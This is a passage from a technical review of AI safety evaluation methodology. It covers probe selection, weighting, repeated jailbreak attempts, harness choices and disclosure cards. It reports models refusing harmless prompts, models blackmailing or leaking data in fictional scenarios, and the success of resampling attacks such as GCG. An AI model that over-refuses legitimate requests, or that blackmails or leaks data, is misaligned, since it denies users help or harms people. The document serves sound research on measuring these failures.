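If the predictions average 60% on the whole benchmark and 62% on the sample, and the model actually scores 70% on the sample, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 62) = 68%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't push it systematically up or down. The gains over a plain average were modest and also shrank as the new models got better.

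Neither study focused on safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into one group for choosing items and another for checking the results, so their low errors apply to the easier case, where new models resemble old ones. A model with an unusual approach to refusals could be as hard to predict as an unusually capable one. BenchMIRT hasn't been tested on such models either, since Ai2 fitted it to models released by March 2025.

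### Three aims that need different probes

A probe that helps to rank models may be useless for estimating how often users will meet a failure, and the other way round.

| Aim | Suitable probes | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models | Items that some models pass and others fail | Items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails |
| Estimate the failure rate in use | A random sample of real requests | Most rare and severe failures |
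| Find rare, severe failures | Attacks and scenarios aimed at the worst harms | Ordinary requests |

Suppose 99% of models refuse a request for help with a nerve agent. For a typical model, P(1 − P) is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an item with an even chance. With equal discrimination, the nerve agent probe carries about one twenty-fifth of the information, so a method that picks items to rank models will usually drop it. The evaluator won't notice the one model in a hundred that helps. If every model refuses, the item carries no information about differences between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before their analysis, which makes sense for comparing models but would be a mistake in a check before release.

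This conflict is more serious for safety than for mathematics. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that many models score near the maximum on safety benchmarks, and that these benchmarks cover different kinds of harm instead of one shared ability. Selecting questions that measure a shared dimension can therefore remove a whole kind of harm from the test. In BenchMIRT's analysis, HarmBench's copyright questions were much less related to the safety dimension than its other questions were. An evaluator who kept only the questions most related to that dimension would probably lose most of the copyright questions, and category coverage would fall even though the shorter test still ranked models well.

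Ai2 also warns that someone could deliberately remove the most informative safety questions, producing a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. A short test that reproduces a benchmark's score also has the same limits as the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their own tests don't show that the original benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

### No failures in 300 probes

If a model passes every probe, an evaluator can still work out how high its failure rate might be. Let p be the chance of failure on each probe. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

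(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which is also why it is called the *rule of three*. For 300 probes, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million probes without a failure.

The rule assumes that the probes are independent. If the 300 probes are 20 requests in 15 paraphrases each, the results for one request will tend to agree. A common approximation for the effective number of probes is

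n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of paraphrases per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 probes are worth 300 / 8 = 37.5, and the bound rises to about 8%. If paraphrases always gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent probes and the bound would be about 14%. Running the same prompt several times creates the same problem.

The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the probes. Someone who draws 300 requests at random from last month's traffic gets a bound for similar traffic. The bound doesn't apply to attackers or to speakers of a language missing from the sample. It also doesn't apply to the 80 probes from the combination grid, because the evaluator chose them to fill the grid rather than to match how often people send such requests. Even with a suitable sample, the bound applies only to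 the mix as a whole. If the 300 requests are spread evenly over five languages, each language has 60 requests and its own bound is about 5%.

Grading errors loosen the bound further. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, a 1% bound covers only the failures it catches, so the bound on all failures is 1.25%.

A true bound of 1% can also leave room for serious harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and the model always complies. On a service with a million requests a day, the model would give 100 dangerous replies a day while staying far below the bound.

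Searching directly for failures is more likely to find them than random sampling, but an unsuccessful search doesn't give a simple upper bound on how often they occur, because each attempt depends on the last and isn't drawn at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks in such a search doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

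## How the choice of probes biases a trustworthiness score

A trustworthiness score usually combines results from several families of probes, such as attacks, bias questions and harmless requests. Two evaluators can agree on two models' failure rates in every family and still disagree about which model is safer if they weight the families differently.

### Weights

Let fₖ be a model's failure rate on probe family k, and wₖ the weight that the evaluation gives to that family, with the weights summing to 1. The overall failure rate is

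F = Σₖ wₖ fₖ

The table applies this to two invented models. On harmless requests, a failure means that the model refused.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on attacks | 5% | 20% |
| Failure rate on bias questions | 30% | 15% |
| Failure rate on harmless requests | 40% | 10% |
| Overall, equal weights | 25% | 15% |
| Overall, weights of 80/10/10 | 11% | 18.5% |
| Overall, harmless requests left out | 17.5% | 17.5% |

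Model B looks safer when the three families of probes have equal weight, and model A looks safer when attacks count for 80%. The two tie if the evaluator drops the harmless requests and weights attacks and bias questions equally. If bias questions and harmless requests split the remaining weight equally, the order changes when attacks count for 60%.

Let uₖ be the weights that matter in use. The bias from using the wrong weights is

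bias = Σₖ (wₖ − uₖ) fₖ

A positive bias makes a model look less safe than it is, and a negative bias makes it look safer. If weights of 80/10/10 are right for a product, equal weights add 14 points to model A's failure rate and subtract 3.5 points from model B's. If a model failed equally often in every family, its score would have no bias under any weights.

The right weights depend on how often each kind of request arrives and how much each failure matters. Suppose 1% of a product's requests are attacks, 9% raise questions of bias and 90% are harmless. If the score weights the failure rates on these three kinds of request 80/10/10, one successful attack counts as much as 720 needless refusals, and one biased answer counts as much as ten. Someone who disagrees with those ratios would need different weights.

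Even with the right weights, the probes within a family may be easier or harder than the requests they stand for. If f̂ₖ is the failure rate on the probes and fₖ the rate in use, the total error is

Σₖ wₖ f̂ₖ − Σₖ uₖ fₖ = Σₖ (wₖ − uₖ) fₖ + Σₖ wₖ (f̂ₖ − fₖ)

The first sum on the right comes from the weights and the second from unrepresentative probes.

### Leaving out harmless requests

Testing a model only on attacks gives harmless requests a weight of zero in the score. A model that refuses everything would therefore get a perfect score, even though nobody could use it.

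*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused to explain how to kill an opponent in a video game, even though its response acknowledged that the question was about a game. Mistral's 7B model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. A trustworthiness score would therefore be too high for Llama 2 if it used only the unsafe prompts and for Mistral if it used only the safe ones.

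A model can also go from refusing too many safe prompts to refusing too few toxic ones between versions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 difficult safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4% of the safe prompts, and the January 2024 version refused 12.7%. The later version also refused fewer of the toxic prompts, only 62%. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Adding a system prompt that asked for safe and helpful replies made GPT-3.5-turbo refuse around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more safe ones. For Mistral Large the increases were about 20% and 10%, so the trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and answering safe ones differs between models.

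Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no trade-off among 21 open models between refusing safe prompts and giving harmful replies to toxic ones. The correlation between the two was −0.03. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
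| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Cui and colleagues count a failure whenever a model doesn't refuse a toxic prompt, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas accept a reply that engages with the prompt without doing harm. Several of the 21 models also had harmful reply rates near zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. Airavata's high refusal rate would still mislead anyone who took it as a sign of safety.

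In *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence found that refusal rates also misrank newer models. They gave 19 models the same 141 prompts on protein design, in sets of three that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate, but its refusals separated the risk levels best, with a Youden's J of 0.79. Ranking by J assumes that a model should refuse more as the risk level rises, which is debatable here because even the riskiest prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

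Needless refusals can come from a separate classifier rather than the model. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5's replies to 17.4% of OR-Bench's difficult safe prompts, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier accounts for almost three quarters of these refusals.

### Public probes

When developers train a model on public probes, they inflate its trustworthiness score and make competing models that weren't trained on those probes look worse by comparison.

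Developers respond to published tests. After an early version of the XSTest paper and other criticism, Meta stopped recommending its system prompt for Llama 2, and full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. Röttger and colleagues also showed Mistral how its model had replied to the unsafe prompts, and Mistral soon added a system prompt with safety instructions. Changes like these can also help users, so a better score on a public test can reflect a real improvement.

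Old public tests of refusal are now easy for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. For harmful prompts, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a public set of attacks from Anthropic, while none did on AIR-Bench 2024.

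These contrasts could come from training on the old prompts, or from a real improvement in models combined with harder new tests. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can write new prompts to the same recipe as the public ones. Suppose a model fails 2% of the public prompts and 12% of the new ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the 10-point gap is the benefit of having seen the public prompts or close copies of them. The evaluator can check that the sets are equally hard by testing a model trained before the public set appeared, which should fail both equally often.

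### Probes kept because one model failed them

Evaluators often make a test harder by keeping only the prompts that a particular model failed. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail. If the evaluator keeps the 100 that A failed and reuses the recorded replies, A fails 100% of the new test and B fails 40%. Keeping B's failures instead reverses the result, although the two models did equally well on the full set.

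Choosing prompts this way can also favour the model used to choose them. If A's developer fixes those 100 failures and then publishes the prompts as a benchmark, A fails none of them and B still fails 40%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect in tests of language understanding. They filtered out the items that were easy for an "adversary" model, using each of 18 different adversaries in turn. Filtering with stronger adversaries lowered other models' scores more. In smaller experiments on two datasets whose items had been collected with a model in the loop, scores fell broadly, but those of the model used to collect the items fell disproportionately.

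OR-Bench's difficult subset has a milder form of the same weakness, since it keeps safe prompts that several of the largest or newest models refused. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 model refused slightly less often than the two smaller ones. On the difficult subset, it refused 96.0% of prompts, while the smaller models refused 91.0% and 87.4%. Cui and colleagues suspect that the way they built the subset caused this reversal, and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

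Using several models to select prompts spreads the penalty across those models but doesn't remove it. A new model from an unrelated developer may still score higher than the older ones partly because nobody used its failures to build the test.

### Hand-picked scenarios

Some of the best-known safety results come from a few elaborate scenarios in which a model does something alarming, such as blackmailing an employee. Suppose a researcher tries 50 scenarios, and the model misbehaves in 80% of runs in three of them and never in the other 47. Reporting only those three gives a failure rate of 80%, while the average over all 50 is 4.8%.

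In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on scheming, by which they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They compare the field to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, where they think researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the apes too readily and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

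Such scenarios can be defended because one example is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accepts this purpose for red teaming, the practice of searching for ways to make a system misbehave. Red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" and reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, without estimating how common they are. A safety engineer may learn more from the three alarming scenarios than from the 47 uneventful ones, but it would be a mistake to treat the 80% as a rate for ordinary use.

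Running the same scenarios on many models makes the evidence less anecdotal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using published fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. Across 100 decisions per model, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked 85% of the time and o3-mini 1%. Another grader ranked the models almost identically. The scenarios reveal large differences between models, but they can't show how often real users would create such situations. The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios, since results on the two halves of the test correlated at only 0.70.

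Choosing scenarios because they produce alarming results makes a model look less safe than it is. A developer who shows only scenarios in which its model behaves well creates the opposite bias.

### Probes that mostly track ability

A model may also score well on a safety test because it is generally capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far this is true of common safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and standardized each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its ability score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between ability and each safety benchmark, with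 higher safety scores always meaning safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ questions whose passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ questions whose passage doesn't settle the answer | −0.37 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −0.67 |
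| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

(A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training.) About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with ability. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 across its own selection of 17 benchmarks. TruthfulQA correlated with ability at least as strongly as ability benchmarks usually correlate with one another. The two BBQ rows show how much the result depends on the choice of probes within one benchmark. An evaluator who mostly includes questions with an answer in the passage is largely testing reading comprehension, and a developer can improve that score by training a bigger model.

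Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain in ability as progress on safety. Their argument is about who deserves credit for an improvement, which can still be valuable. A patient who asks a medical question benefits from a true answer even if the model gives it only because it knows more. The researchers also note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The correlation for weapons knowledge is strongly negative because the benchmark counts correct answers against the model.

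Later work on agents has found no consistent link between ability and safety. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA together to measure ability. The correlation between ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in 21 models, but −0.16 after the researchers extended the set to 40. The correlation between ability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 in 21 models to 0.34 in 41. These shifts are within the margin of error, so the data don't show whether newer models differ from older ones. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures a model's inclination to take dangerous actions, reports only a weak correlation with ratings on Chatbot Arena.

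The scoring rule can determine whether a safety test tracks ability. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, a model labels recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe sessions the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right (precision). Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe sessions correctly labeled safe correlated with it at only 0.16.

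F1 also rewards indiscriminate suspicion. Since 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, a program that labels every session unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent.

Other tests can make a weak model look safer than it is. AgentHarm scores how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the second-lowest score on GPQA. These scores don't show how much of the model's apparent safety came from refusing and how much from incompetence. On R-Judge, the same model judged only 4% of the safe sessions to be safe, the lowest share of the 18. Probes that depend on ability can therefore bias a safety comparison towards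 strong models or towards weak ones.

### The number of attempts

If an attack has an independent 2% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100. One evaluator could report an attack success rate of 2% and another 87% for the same model and prompts. As with garak's hit@k, the increase is smaller when a few prompts account for most of the successes.

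Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can be compared at all. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which an evaluator has to define through a *threat model*. The threat model sets out what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often, and the conditions of the attack, such as access to the model. The evaluator also has to say how individual attempts combine into success or failure on a goal. A comparison between two rates then has to meet two conditions:

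- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing.
- **Measurement validity:** each reported rate must be an accurate estimate of its own probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical trial. If doctors compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, the new treatment has an unfair advantage, and adding more patients doesn't remove that advantage.

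A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves that string over 500 steps, after which the researchers counted a single reply. Generation Exploitation draws eight replies under each of 49 decoding settings, and only the most promising of the 392 counts. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

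To find out how much repetition contributes, the researchers sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At high temperatures, some prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

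Trying plain harmful prompts many times can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Another published study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries but tried plain harmful prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain prompts worked 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave 160 plain prompts 50 tries each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded. They used a different grader, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

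The probes behind a rate can also fail the second condition. The same study treated ten prompts on political activities as requests that violate providers' rules, and reported a success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model can therefore look unsafe on this test because it answers acceptable questions.

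A grader whose errors differ between models can create a false gap between their scores even when it is equally accurate on both. In one of the researchers' examples, attacks succeed half the time against each model and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

A model looks less safe when an attacker gets more attempts at each prompt, so a comparison that uses different numbers of attempts can favour the model tested with fewer. Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeed against its model 5% of the time with one attempt, and cites a rival's published rate of 40% with ten. If every prompt has the same chance of success and attempts are independent, the developer's model would also have a rate of about 40% with ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the two models are equally vulnerable.

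### The mean and the worst case

An average over families can hide a family in which the model does badly. In the original XSTest study, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of all safe prompts but 52% of harmless questions about the private details of fictional characters. Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar problem with groups of people. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people, and Airavata gave harmful replies to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate of any combination of group and model.

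Evaluators can therefore report the failure rate of the worst family, max fₖ, alongside the mean. In the example at the start of this section, the worst rate is 40% for model A and 20% for model B, so B looks better on this measure however the evaluator weights the families. But the worst rate also ignores severity. A's 40% are needless refusals, while B's 20% are successful attacks, which many buyers would consider worse.

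Averaging across families makes a model with one serious weakness look safer than it is, while scoring by the worst family tends to make models look less safe than they are when each family has few prompts. Suppose a model truly fails 10% of the time in each of ten families, and the evaluator tests each family with 25 prompts. By chance, the worst of the ten will on average have a failure rate of about 20%. Splitting the same prompts into more families increases this exaggeration. An evaluator can remove it by testing the worst family again on new prompts, because chance failures in the first test won't carry over to the second.

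## Fixing, varying and disclosing the setup

No setup is neutral, so evaluators have to decide what to hold constant, and their choice determines what the results can show. They can run every model through the same harness, tune the harness to each model, or run each model through many configurations and report the spread.

### One harness for every model

If every model runs in the same harness, a difference in setup can't explain a gap between their scores. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as the minimal coding agent mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models. ARC Prize's Standard harness serves the same purpose for ARC-AGI-3.

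When models are compared in a locked harness, the ranking holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues accept this method as valid, but they cite a harness that engineers had tuned for one model and that gave a lower score with another. They also doubt that adding more benchmarks would average out such effects, because each benchmark has its own harness and the effects may not cancel.

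According to NAAIMES, evaluators should always grade every model's replies with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and inference settings depends on what they want to learn.

### A harness tuned to each model

In *capability elicitation*, an evaluator adjusts the prompts, tools and budget to suit a model, to find out what it can do at its best. The gains can be large. Zhang and colleagues list Grok 4's scores on SWE-bench Verified as 58.6% with the open scaffold SWE-agent and 72–75% with the scaffold from xAI, the model's developer. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, an automated search for harness improvements raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

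Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current ability. It also warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", where the evaluator keeps adjusting the setup until it fits the test. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets:

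- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions for trying things out by hand.
- **Tuning set:** 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** 20–30% of the questions, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

The split makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune with 375 and keep 120 for the final score. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 3.7 points with 120 questions and 1.8 points with all 500. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark doesn't need to use most of the questions for tuning.

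Separate questions prevent overfitting, but the score still depends on how much effort the evaluator put into prompting. Suppose two models are equally able, and the true effects of prompts on each model's score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Trying 20 prompts on one model and picking the best raises its score by 5.6 points on average, while picking the better of two prompts for the other raises its score by only 1.7. The first model then leads by about 4 points on fresh questions only because the evaluator tried more prompts on it. Giving each model the same number of trials reduces this problem, although an evaluator may still be more skilled at prompting a familiar model.

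### Many configurations

An evaluator can instead vary the settings as part of the experiment. Li, Fan and Zhuang cite Mizrahi and colleagues' argument for evaluating with multiple prompts, and extend the idea to decoding, worked examples and scoring in their *SafetyRepro* grid. The spread in results shows whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes, at least among the settings tested.

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in two harnesses while holding the tasks, their order, the grading script and the stopping rules constant. Suppose model A scores 60% in the first harness and 70% in the second, while model B scores 62% and 66%. The second harness adds 10 points for A and 4 for B, an interaction of 6 points, and the models' ranking reverses. If B had scored 50% and 54%, the interaction would be the same but A would lead in both harnesses. Zhang and colleagues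 therefore want evaluators to report the number of reversals as well as the size of the interaction.

Larger grids quickly become expensive. With 4 prompt templates, 3 decoding settings, 2 graders and 5 repeats, the count is

4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 runs per model and benchmark

For ten models and five benchmarks, that is 6,000 runs. Both graders can read the same replies, so each model only has to produce 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 sets of replies per benchmark. For a benchmark with 300 probes, that is still 18,000 replies and 36,000 verdicts per model.

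A *fractional design* runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the evaluator can still estimate the effect of each setting. The 4 × 3 × 2 grid has 24 configurations. The table lists 12 of them, with one grader, A or B, for each pairing of template and decoding setting.

| | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | A | B | A |
| Template 2 | B | A | B |
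| Template 3 | A | B | A |
| Template 4 | B | A | B |

With five repeats, this design takes 60 graded runs instead of 120. Both graders score runs from every template and every decoding setting. Grader A scores templates 1 and 3 more often, so a plain average of its verdicts would partly reflect those templates, and the evaluator needs a regression to separate grader effects from template effects. The design can't show whether one grader is unusually harsh on a particular combination of template and decoding setting.

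This fraction halves the grading, which helps when people or expensive models do it, but the model still has to produce 60 sets of replies. *Multi-prompt estimation* reduces the number of replies too, by testing each probe in only a few configurations and estimating the results for the rest. For example, an evaluator could run each of the 300 probes once in each of 3 pairings of template and decoding setting, chosen at random from the 12. That takes 900 replies instead of 18,000, and each pairing gets about 75 probes.

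Some pairings will get easier probes than others by chance, so the evaluator has to correct for difficulty. A common approach is to fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = ease of the probe + effect of the configuration

where p is the chance that the model passes. The fitted formula then predicts the results for the combinations that never ran. A simpler calculation shows why this works. Suppose the model passes 80% of the 75 probes in one configuration. In other configurations it passes 84% of those same probes, compared with 78% of all probes. The 75 probes are about 6 points easier than average, so a rough estimate for the whole set is 74%.

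The formula assumes that a configuration shifts the odds equally for every probe. A tight output limit breaks this assumption because it cuts off long answers but not short ones. With a single reply per combination, the evaluator also can't separate such effects from random variation. A sensible compromise is to use the formula to find the configurations that look worst, and then run those in full.

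NIST's report AI 800-3 applies related regression models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The regressions estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variance comes from each source. NIST found that the regressions quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. Few harnesses offer even a simple margin of error, so most evaluators would need separate software for this analysis.

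### Which setup suits which decision

| Decision | Suitable setup | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models does better under equal conditions | One harness for both, with a second as a check | The gap, and whether the order held |
| Whether a dangerous ability is below a limit | A harness tuned to each model, with a generous budget | The best score, and the effort behind it |
| Whether unsafe behaviour is rare enough | Many configurations, including attacks | The average and the worst confirmed result |
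| Which product to buy | The buyer's own settings, with the variations its users will cause | Failures on the buyer's own tasks |

A weak setup gives false reassurance about a dangerous ability. If the limit on a hacking test is 50%, a model that scores 30% with a default prompt and 55% after tuning is over the limit, but an evaluator who used only the default would conclude that it is under. On a refusal test, tuning the prompt for the best score is what gives false reassurance, because it shows how safely the model can behave when someone is helping it to, which attackers won't do.

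A common harness is less useful to a buyer. NAAIMES advises evaluators to approximate real use as far as practical, including its prompt format, style of interaction and task difficulty. The results may not be comparable with those on any leaderboard.

### Harness Cards and GRID cards

Readers need to know which setup an evaluator used. In May 2026, two research groups proposed standard forms for reporting it. Zhang and colleagues' *Harness Card* is for agents and has seven layers. The right-hand column below condenses their example, which describes the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

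| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, file and network access, limits on steps and time | Isolated container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions, error messages | Relevant tools only; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Memory limit, summaries, retrieval of old steps | 32,000 tokens; old steps summarised; five relevant ones retrieved |
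| Scheduling | Stopping rule, retries, returns to earlier states | Three attempts; can go back up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can audit failures | Full logs; ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's output | Self-checks; output validation; detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | A list of permitted tools |

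The card lets a reader compare two harnesses layer by layer and see where a score difference might come from. It doesn't require any particular harness. A short card can easily omit something important. The example doesn't mention network access, and agents with web access have looked up benchmark answers online.

The *GRID card* from Li, Fan and Zhuang covers one model on one benchmark and puts more weight on how stable the result is. It records:

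- the setting used on every axis, including the template, decoding and scoring rule, with an identifier for the model's weights
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named group of configurations
- how often those configurations disagree about whether the model passes a threshold set by someone outside the study
- how stable the ranking is, if the score is used to compare models
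- everything the evaluator didn't vary, such as other question samples, model sizes or system prompts.

Qwen-2.5's scores on TruthfulQA in the *SafetyRepro* grid ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, with an average of 54.0%. A GRID card would report all three figures, along with the compliance flip rate of 38% at a threshold of 50%. Readers who saw only the highest score couldn't tell how much the results varied.

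Li, Fan and Zhuang warn that whoever chooses the group of configurations can game the card. In their own data, Mistral ranks first in all 12 TruthfulQA configurations that use log-probability scoring. If Mistral's developer listed only those 12 on its card, every entry would be true and the ranking would look perfectly stable, even though Qwen or Yi ranks first in other configurations in the full grid.

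They call the card a starting point, with no organisation yet to adopt or enforce it. A version fit for regulation would need to cover deployment settings such as moderation, routing and region, and an authority other than the developer would have to govern it. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether disclosure alone can stop evaluators from choosing a harness that favours their model. Locking the harness would limit that choice, but they think it would also slow improvements to harnesses.

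### What to disclose about the probes

Both cards mainly cover the harness. A reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose the probes, because that choice can reverse a safety comparison even under identical settings. The following example is an invented test of a bank's customer service chatbot.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 300 customer requests from September; 200 published prompt-injection attacks |
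| Selection rule | Requests drawn at random; attacks chosen before testing any model |
| Weights | Customer requests 50%, attacks 50% |
| Exclusions | 12 requests with account details removed; English only; no conversations longer than one turn |
| Attempts | One per customer request; five per attack, with any success counted as a failure of the chatbot |

In the selection rule, the evaluator should state whether anyone added or removed probes after seeing a model's replies, and name that model. Under exclusions, the evaluator should list both the individual probes they dropped and the whole areas they never covered. The 12 removed requests matter because customers who share account details may be the ones a mistake would harm most.

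Suppose the chatbot fails on 4% of customer requests and 20% of attacks. With equal weights, its overall failure rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%. A bank that gives attacks a weight of 80% can recalculate the rate as 16.8%. The reported number of attempts per attack also matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, allowing only one would lower the failure rate on attacks to about 4.4% and the equally weighted overall rate to 4.2%. Publishing the result of each attempt would let readers calculate these single-attempt rates without that assumption.

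### Checks before trusting a run

Disclosure doesn't help if the harness is broken, so evaluators should first test it on cases with known results, as Chen did with τ-bench's grader. The simplest test is to run an agent that does nothing and should fail, which takes little effort and catches serious faults. But for some tasks the correct solution is to change nothing, such as when a user requests a refund that the rules forbid. The evaluator should identify those tasks beforehand and expect the idle agent to pass their database check. For a chatbot, programs that refuse everything or comply with everything can serve as similar controls.

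NAAIMES recommends a series of small runs before the full one. The evaluator can compare early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean the provider is serving a degraded version of the model. Reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, can reveal misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals that an average score doesn't show. A random sample of 20 transcripts has an 88% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 10% of replies, but only an 18% chance for a fault that affects 1%. Evaluators can search for rarer faults with keyword rules or a language model, but NAAIMES advises checking the language model's findings against human labels.

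Full logs can also let researchers correct the results of a faulty run. Chen had to correct the τ-bench verdicts by replaying logged tool calls, because the benchmark had no fixed random seed and the provider didn't guarantee unchanged model versions. All 33,402 recorded tool results matched the replay character for character, which is strong evidence that the corrected verdicts reflect what the agents did.

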